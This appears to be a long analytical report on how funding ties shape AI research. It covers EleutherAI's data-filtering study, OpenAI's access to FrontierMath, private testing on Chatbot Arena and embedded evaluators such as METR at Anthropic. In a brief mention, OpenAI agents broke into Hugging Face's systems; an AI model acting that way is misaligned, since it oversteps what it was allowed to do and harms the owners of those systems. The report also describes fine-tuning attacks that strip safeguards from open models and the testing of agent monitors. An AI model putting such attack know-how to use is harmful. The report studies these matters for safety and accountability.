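Biderman also declined a prominent venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its charitable status, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The offer was more than 30 times the group's annual budget of under $3 million. With investors to repay, EleutherAI would have had a strong reason to keep its best work private. The refusal is good evidence that its leaders would not sell control of the group, but weaker evidence that they would refuse a sponsor small favours, such as letting it offer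 a model first, because the group gives up much less by granting them.

When EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit in 2023, it said it would concentrate on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment, ethics and evaluation instead of building new models. It explained, in The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, that researchers could now get large models elsewhere. Biderman later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy much the same thing, adding that the other groups building them had far higher budgets.

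Philanthropic funding explains this change better than the interests of the group's computing sponsors, since a company that rents out chips would presumably prefer its partners to train bigger models. By 2025 the group's funders included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which had long paid for research on the risks of AI. But members had been discussing alignment since the group began, so the money may just have let them do more of what they already wanted to do.

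### Filtering training data for open-weight models

EleutherAI continued to train some models, and one of its main safety projects depended on training them from scratch. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own text. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, for example by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo these safeguards.

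In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They measured its knowledge with a public set of harmless questions on related subjects.

First, software searched every training document for a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look. A small language model then checked whether each of the remaining documents was about the unwanted subjects. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

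They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the weapons-related questions but about as well on unrelated subjects. Next the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filters had removed. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards.

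A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a web search. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that scrambles the model's internal handling of a subject, helped prevent this. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the computing required would not stop a determined attacker. They expect good training text would be harder to get, since the dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The models were also small and weaker than others of their size. A multiple-choice test of knowledge cannot show whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

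CoreWeave donated the chips that EleutherAI used to develop the filters, the attacks ran on a British public supercomputer, and a Cambridge fellowship partly supported O'Brien. The main training used far more computing than the filters did, but the acknowledgements do not identify who paid for it. They credit the computing company Prime Intellect with helping to resolve hardware faults during that training.

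CoreWeave has an interest in the result because if developers can make open models safer, governments have less reason to restrict them, and more people will rent chips to run them. There is no sign that this interest affected the findings. Seven of the ten authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell computing, and the paper reports both the attack that beat every defence and a failed attempt to protect models with false biology texts. The researchers released their models and code but held back the text that the filters had caught.

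Industrial selection, in which companies shape a field by choosing which researchers to support, is a more plausible concern than bias in this one paper. If companies that profit from openness give computing power to groups that already favour it, the field will produce more work on how to release models safely and less on which models to keep private.

### When a sponsor leaves

Losing a sponsor affects which studies a group does next, though not the results it has already published. Safety research is vulnerable because projects like *Deep Ignorance* are expensive. Researchers have to filter training text before they train a model, so they can't study filtering on a model that another company has already trained. A group that can no longer afford to train its own models has to give up this line of work. Someone also has to maintain the group's existing releases by fixing faults and answering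 requests to remove data.

Stability AI supported both EleutherAI and LAION, then ran short of money. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and new investors rescued the company that June. The effect on the two groups is hard to trace. The Chronicle of Philanthropy still listed Stability AI among EleutherAI's backers in February 2025. By then EleutherAI also had grants from foundations and Hugging Face, which would have reduced the effect of losing any one sponsor. EleutherAI had places for 20 full-time researchers in 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, but no public evidence connects the decline to Stability AI.

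The departures from Ai2 in 2026 came after its largest funder, a foundation rather than a company, stopped giving it an overall annual budget. Reports since then conflict on whether Ai2 will keep training its language models from scratch.

If Ai2 started from another company's open-weight model instead, it would save most of the cost. It could publish its own additions, but it could publish the original model's training data only if the company released it. Ai2 would then depend on a company even if it took no money from one. Google's November 2026 grant does not solve this problem, because it pays for climate models. The change in funding and the departures are well documented, but the claim that the funding change altered any particular release is only an inference.

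Nvidia is a more direct example of dependence on a company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct. On 14 November Lambert warned that Huang had been "flooding the zone with funding" for open models and that the money would very likely stop. Lambert thought that Nvidia's commercial interest in openness had not changed, but that the scale of its support had been Huang's personal bet and any successor would be busy keeping the company stable.

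Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and there is no public sign that it cut any support before then. Lambert's warning is therefore evidence of how exposed open-model researchers are, not of actual cuts. Their funding came into doubt for reasons unrelated to their work. Ai2 is among those exposed because Nvidia is a partner in its project with the National Science Foundation. A five-year commitment like this should survive a change of chief executive better than support that depends on one person's enthusiasm.

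Lambert also worried about losing Huang's political protection. He feared that American states, and then the federal government, would pass careless restrictions on open models, and he thought Huang had been willing to use his power to prevent that. A nonprofit can benefit from this help without receiving any money from Nvidia. The same lobbying could protect useful research and also block a sensible rule about testing models before release.

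More money would not necessarily make up for the loss of a sponsor. Lambert agreed with Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, that American open-model projects lack talented people more than money. If they are right, Ai2 may find it harder to replace the team that went to Microsoft than to replace a lost grant.

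## Benchmarks paid for by the companies they test

When an AI company pays for a benchmark, it may see the questions before its competitors do, and it can then advertise its score as an independent evaluation. OpenAI was in this position with FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems it commissioned from Epoch AI. Large developers gained a different advantage on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, without commissioning any questions.

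### How OpenAI's role stayed secret

A FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each has an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems secret because a model trained on a problem might repeat the answer without solving it.

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and chose OpenAI, which provided money and technical advice and ordered 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. Epoch AI does not publish what companies pay it, so the amount OpenAI paid is unknown.

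Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before unveiling its o3 model on 20 December. For about six weeks, readers of the FrontierMath paper could not tell who had paid for it. Epoch AI then added a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On the same day, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

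The footnote did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems and many of the answers. This became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained online that the mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's role. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. People willing to help a nonprofit measure AI may not want to help OpenAI improve it.

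Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. In its formal clarification, Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but that it had not told many of them. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the public did not know the sponsor's name, but Epoch AI was responsible for telling its own contributors so little.

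### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI owned all 300 problems and, in January 2025, had access to the questions and solutions except for a planned holdout set. Epoch AI was preparing this set of 50 problems so that outsiders could check OpenAI's reported scores. OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

Besiroglu's apology suggested that this set already existed. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the group was still developing it and could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had run its own test of the model. So when OpenAI announced the o3 result, nobody outside the company could check it on unseen problems.

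The protection was also incomplete, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI was stricter with Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that OpenAI commissioned later. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. In the three easier tiers, OpenAI had all 290 private questions and 237 of the solutions.

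OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot read a verbal agreement, and it is unclear whether this one covered other uses, such as running trial versions of a model on the problems to see which did best.

### Two scores for o3

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3. It scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana, compared with the 25% OpenAI had advertised. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but the higher one received more attention.

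The two scores can differ for innocent reasons. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and work through a problem in steps. It also used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The models were different too. The ARC Prize Foundation said every released version was smaller than the December version, which it had tested on its own benchmark. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the public model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

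The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, the score on that set would have been only about 16%. The rest must come from the model, the way OpenAI ran it, or OpenAI's access to the solutions. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

The way a company runs a model can greatly affect its score. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, describes a more recent case involving ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter, made for OpenAI's models, that preserves their hidden reasoning between steps. OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch announcement.

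### Training on the test

With access to FrontierMath, OpenAI could have done harm by training models on the problems, tuning models to the style of the test, or choosing when to publicise it. The evidence differs for each of these.

A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the ones Epoch AI held out. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several later models, including GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

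| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never received, the opposite of what memorising would produce. But those problems may be easier, which could hide some memorising. Testing a Google or Anthropic model on the same two groups of problems would help check this. If that model had a similar gap, the gap would come from the problems rather than from OpenAI's access.

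On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true gap could be as large as 25 points, or the model could be slightly better on the held-out problems. A holdout set this small could easily fail to detect that a model had memorised a few answers, though it would detect memorisation of most of them.

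These results also provide no direct evidence about the December 2024 version of o3. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said publicly that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide o3's development, and no public evidence contradicts this.

Memorising is a poor explanation for the most recent scores. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models reached 94% on the benchmark by September 2026. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which by then had 41 private problems. If the score covers all 41, the model missed only one, so it must have solved nearly all the problems that Epoch AI had held back.

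Testing a private model usually means sending the held-out questions to its developer, so they do not stay secret forever. Epoch AI can avoid this with open-weight models. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers for data security.

### Tuning to the style of the test

A company can also use a benchmark to guide a model's development. OpenAI had 237 solved problems, so it could test every trial version of a model on them and keep the changes that raised the score. Its competitors could do this only with other hard mathematics problems.

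A holdout set does not detect this, because the held-out problems have the same style as the rest. A model tuned to find answers that a computer can check would improve on both sets of problems, but might improve much less on mathematics that requires a written proof. No public evidence shows that OpenAI tuned its models this way, and McAleese's denial covers this kind of tuning for o3. The best evidence that such tuning works comes from Chatbot Arena.

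### Choosing when to publicise

OpenAI's control over timing is the best documented of the three. The company decided when the public could learn of its role, and gave permission when it had a record to announce. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview quoted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

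OpenAI could not stop Epoch AI from publishing a bad result, and Epoch AI did publish the 10% result. But if o3 had done poorly in December, OpenAI could have left FrontierMath out of the launch and kept its sponsorship private for longer. Companies also choose which scores to advertise on benchmarks they did not pay for, but here OpenAI could see its score privately while the public did not know it had the test.

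### Epoch AI's later contracts

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about company funding and data access before they take part. It also promised to publicly disclose any such agreements with industry, although its client list may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

When choosing partners, Epoch AI asks whether the project will deepen understanding of AI, whether Epoch can publish the work, and whether the partner will make decisions that affect how AI develops. The last question favours the large AI companies, which have the most to gain from a flattering benchmark.

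Later work has mostly followed these commitments. In July 2025 xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed both, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%, with a warning that 8 of the 48 attempts had technical errors. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the disclosure of OpenAI's role beside a chart of the scores, so it now reaches people who never visit Epoch AI's site.

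Epoch AI also kept ownership of its newer benchmark, Open Problems. The benchmark consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there are no solutions to leak. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, paid for the pilot, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* opens by acknowledging the grant. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. It has promised to offer access uniformly and never exclusively, and buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

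As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI can still use the checking programs to tune its models, an advantage its competitors could buy but haven't.

OpenAI also appears on Epoch AI's client list for a 2026 audit of the original FrontierMath. Epoch AI had once known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious, but in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If that many were impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored only about 67%. For most users of the benchmark, these errors probably mattered more than anything OpenAI did with its access.

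### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, founded Chatbot Arena in 2023. It has no fixed questions that could leak, because each visitor types their own request, then reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, which is about 64% for a 100-point lead and about 51% for a 10-point lead.

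Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested many unnamed versions of a model and then published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main ranking before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

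This raises a company's score even if all its versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena, the company that now runs the ranking, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, until new votes pulled it back down.

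The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrank to zero as more votes came in. Arena's objection is fair, but 11 points can still move a model up several places in a ranking where four models fall within 17 points.

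Arena also denied giving anyone special treatment. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for. Larger companies entered more, it said, because they build more. Singh and colleagues suspected that smaller groups did not know they could enter multiple versions.

### Learning what voters like

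Developers also receive the requests that visitors send to their models, and this data is useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit laboratories such as Ai2 and Stanford.

Arena complained that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the real figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as "open". The paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for those with only open weights, for a total of 38.6%.

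To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. They tested each version on ArenaHard, in which another AI model judges answers to a fixed set of 500 requests. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. It improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had learned to do well on this kind of test rather than become more capable overall. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is not its live ranking and has no human voters. Scores on the two are closely correlated, but the experiment does not prove that the live ranking would change as much.

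Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in the live ranking, which it had customised to please human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the ranking's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

Singh and colleagues disclosed that they also had a stake in the dispute. Several of them worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than they expected.

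### From university project to company

The operators accepted some of the criticism. In May, the organisation, then called LMArena, published a policy that treats a score as provisional if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel (LMArena, 2025). The score remains provisional until the released model has 2,000 new votes. Meta's 27 versions would trigger this label, but ten would not. The operators also agreed to list retired models publicly and to release all the votes behind the public ranking. They did not adopt the researchers' main proposals, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions, for example at three.

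By then the project was a company. It had relied on grants and donations before incorporating in April 2025, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. Investors put in $100 million the next month and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The University of California's investment arm helped lead the second round. The company began selling detailed evaluations in September 2025, and its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

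These sales cannot explain the private testing that Singh and colleagues recorded, because the company did not yet exist when they collected that evidence, between January and March 2025. The university project did not charge AI developers, but it already had reason to keep them happy because it depended on them for access to their newest models. The company could now also lose revenue if it offends a large customer. Outsiders can use the published votes to recalculate the public ranking, but they cannot see how many versions a developer tried and discarded.

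## Safety evaluators that depend on the companies they assess

Even safety evaluators that refuse AI companies' money need the companies' permission to study unreleased models and internal records of their development. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. METR used high-level access to examine how fast Anthropic is improving its models and reached a worrying conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for that conclusion before publication.

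### Payment, free model use, access and personal ties

An evaluator can depend on a company in four ways. The company may pay the evaluator, or give it free use of models that it would otherwise have to buy. The company may also control access that the evaluator can't get elsewhere. And the evaluator's donors or staff may have ties to the company, such as shares, a former job there or close friends who work there.

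METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It was previously open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

METR's supporters now include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR lists its funders without amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would lose if one of them left. Despite its ban on company money, METR still has ties to Google. Its funders also include Schmidt Sciences, whose money comes from a Google fortune, and it has worked with Google DeepMind on risk assessments.

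METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, which charge other customers by the token to use their models. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Those for research and engineering matter more than those for testing the donor's own model, because METR would otherwise have to fund that general work itself.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, got 6% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It received nothing from the companies themselves. As of November 2026, it had carried out no paid evaluations, though its policy permits them if it discloses the payment.

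The combined 38% would have been within METR's old limit. Anthropic's managers can't cancel their employees' donations, so this money gives the company less leverage than a contract would. The employees may also give to Transluce because they want somebody to examine their employer critically. But many of them presumably own shares that could lose value after a damaging finding. If they all stopped giving, Transluce would lose nearly a third of its income.

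The share of money tied to these companies could be higher than 38%, because Transluce counts only donors who worked for an AI developer when they gave. If an engineer leaves Anthropic in May and donates Anthropic shares in June, Transluce does not count the gift. Anthropic also adds its own shares to those that employees pledge, which could make it harder to distinguish employees' money from the company's in later years.

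### Anthropic's promise and the Accenture contract

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the September promise in an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He wanted each leading company to give evaluators "such as METR" ongoing access so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and study how it trains its models. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

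On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's staff are to attack the newest models to find weaknesses, run alignment assessments and test safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it acknowledged in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government instead, and said that neither source exists yet.

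Accenture is also a customer of Anthropic and the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code, so a harsh assessment could strain their business relationship. Because Accenture is very large, one contract is probably a small part of its revenue, and it is less vulnerable to losing Anthropic's money than a small nonprofit would be. The people who run the evaluations are more vulnerable, since their jobs may depend on this contract. Stanciuc also pointed out that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

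Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings. It is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and has held early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

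Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't clearly meet this standard, because Anthropic pays for its assessments. METR meets the financial part better, but an evaluator that works on the company's laptops and internal systems surely has some operational dependence.

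Outside funding does not guarantee evaluators access either, because a company that chooses its evaluators can also decline testing. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

METR has also worked on narrower questions about OpenAI's systems. It has tested the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved and reasoned when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In October 2026 the Associated Press reported on OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, one of whom said they had been faulted over communication with METR.

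### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest published assessment of Anthropic concerns whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps build a better one, models could improve faster than anyone can test them.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

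METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before then, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

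Other reasonable methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons why Anthropic's 1.9 was higher. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

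METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate has doubled, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the speed itself, because other things were changing at the same time, and METR thought they had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

It also found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one.

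It's hard to tell which result Anthropic would have preferred. A finding that its research is accelerating supports Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. It might also have pleased investors, since the company listed on the stock market the same month. But the same finding gives governments a reason to regulate Anthropic more strictly. There is no public evidence that any of these interests affected METR's estimate.

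### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR stated that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

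Anthropic's stated reason for the redaction was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. That would add to the danger METR was measuring, and Anthropic would also lose its lead. The redaction therefore serves both safety and commercial purposes, and an outsider who can't see the material can't tell which mattered more.

Some redactions cause less trouble. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions to the public version justified on balance. METR could also confirm that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

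On 20 October 2026 METR published another review, covering the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on how models behave in high-stakes situations. This time the terms gave Anthropic more power, letting it veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR made small changes after feedback from the company but kept all its conclusions.

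Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, when it had a veto, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, when the terms were better for METR. This is probably because METR had seen different material. The October review drew only on the company's internal risk report, while the November assessment used weeks of interviews and data on computing and staff. Closer access gives an evaluator more evidence, including more that the company wants to keep secret.

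The redactions also affected how METR could explain its reasoning, because some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Other experts, who will not see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

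### What readers can still check

Outsiders can test part of METR's estimate of how fast AI is progressing. They can fit their own trend lines to published benchmark scores for released models and see whether progress has sped up since October 2025. They can also question METR's choice of dates and methods, because METR published the range of results that other choices would give.

Readers can't check the claim that AI causes most of the acceleration. They would need to know how much computing power Anthropic used, how many researchers it hired and how those researchers used AI, and the company keeps most of this private. They therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

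Anthropic has confirmed some of the findings. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December to a committee of the British House of Commons, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Anthropic's agreement makes it unlikely that METR badly misunderstood the data, but it doesn't replace an independent check, because Anthropic is the company under assessment.

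The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He agreed there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of the public version, but argued that this was no reason to withhold them from a committee that would see them in confidence. The committee gave Anthropic until 11 December to supply a confidential copy.

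If Anthropic agrees, the committee could check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. It would probably need technical advisers, and the public would then have to trust those advisers as well as METR.

### Findings that Anthropic might not have wanted

METR's record of criticism is the best evidence on whether dependence has softened its work. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI-automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its models, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

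METR then published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR noted that the report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. It had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

By August Anthropic was giving METR more access than before, including a private version of its next risk report, so METR could compare the company's public and internal statements. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly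 be above two.

METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement that the acceleration was below 2 was therefore true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with access to the private report could have made this criticism.

In a separate review on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by that time. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this, and a month later it called METR's findings on acceleration serious.

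OpenAI likewise kept working with Epoch AI after the group published a score for o3 well below the one OpenAI had advertised. Unwelcome findings don't always end a relationship. But these are only two cases, and both groups are well known, so dropping either would have attracted attention. METR has also shown that it can disagree with Anthropic in public, but that doesn't mean it has published every criticism it might have made.

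### Shared funders and social ties

Critics of METR doubt that it is independent enough for the role Amodei described. In the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. The essay appeared in September, before METR had published its assessment.

METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges credited METR for its candour, but argued that under the rules for financial auditors it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Those rules bar auditors from having close personal relationships with the people whose accounts they check.

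The strongest objection about people is that friends can influence an evaluator's judgement without any money being involved, and a policy on donations doesn't address that influence. However, few people understand how the most advanced models work, and many of them have worked together, so banning all such ties would leave few qualified evaluators. It would be easier to exclude particular people from particular assessments.

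The objections about money are less direct. SE Gyges argued that METR is not independent because it accepts free tokens worth many millions of dollars. The essay also traced METR's links to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has since received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving funded. SE Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving had always meant this money for METR, but conceded there was no proof.

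Joe Bak-Coleman, who also led the studies of industry ties in social media research, extended the criticism to the whole field in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He looked at the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. In it, the forum asked companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The forum also established AEF-1, a standard that requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, as Transluce notes in its own policy.

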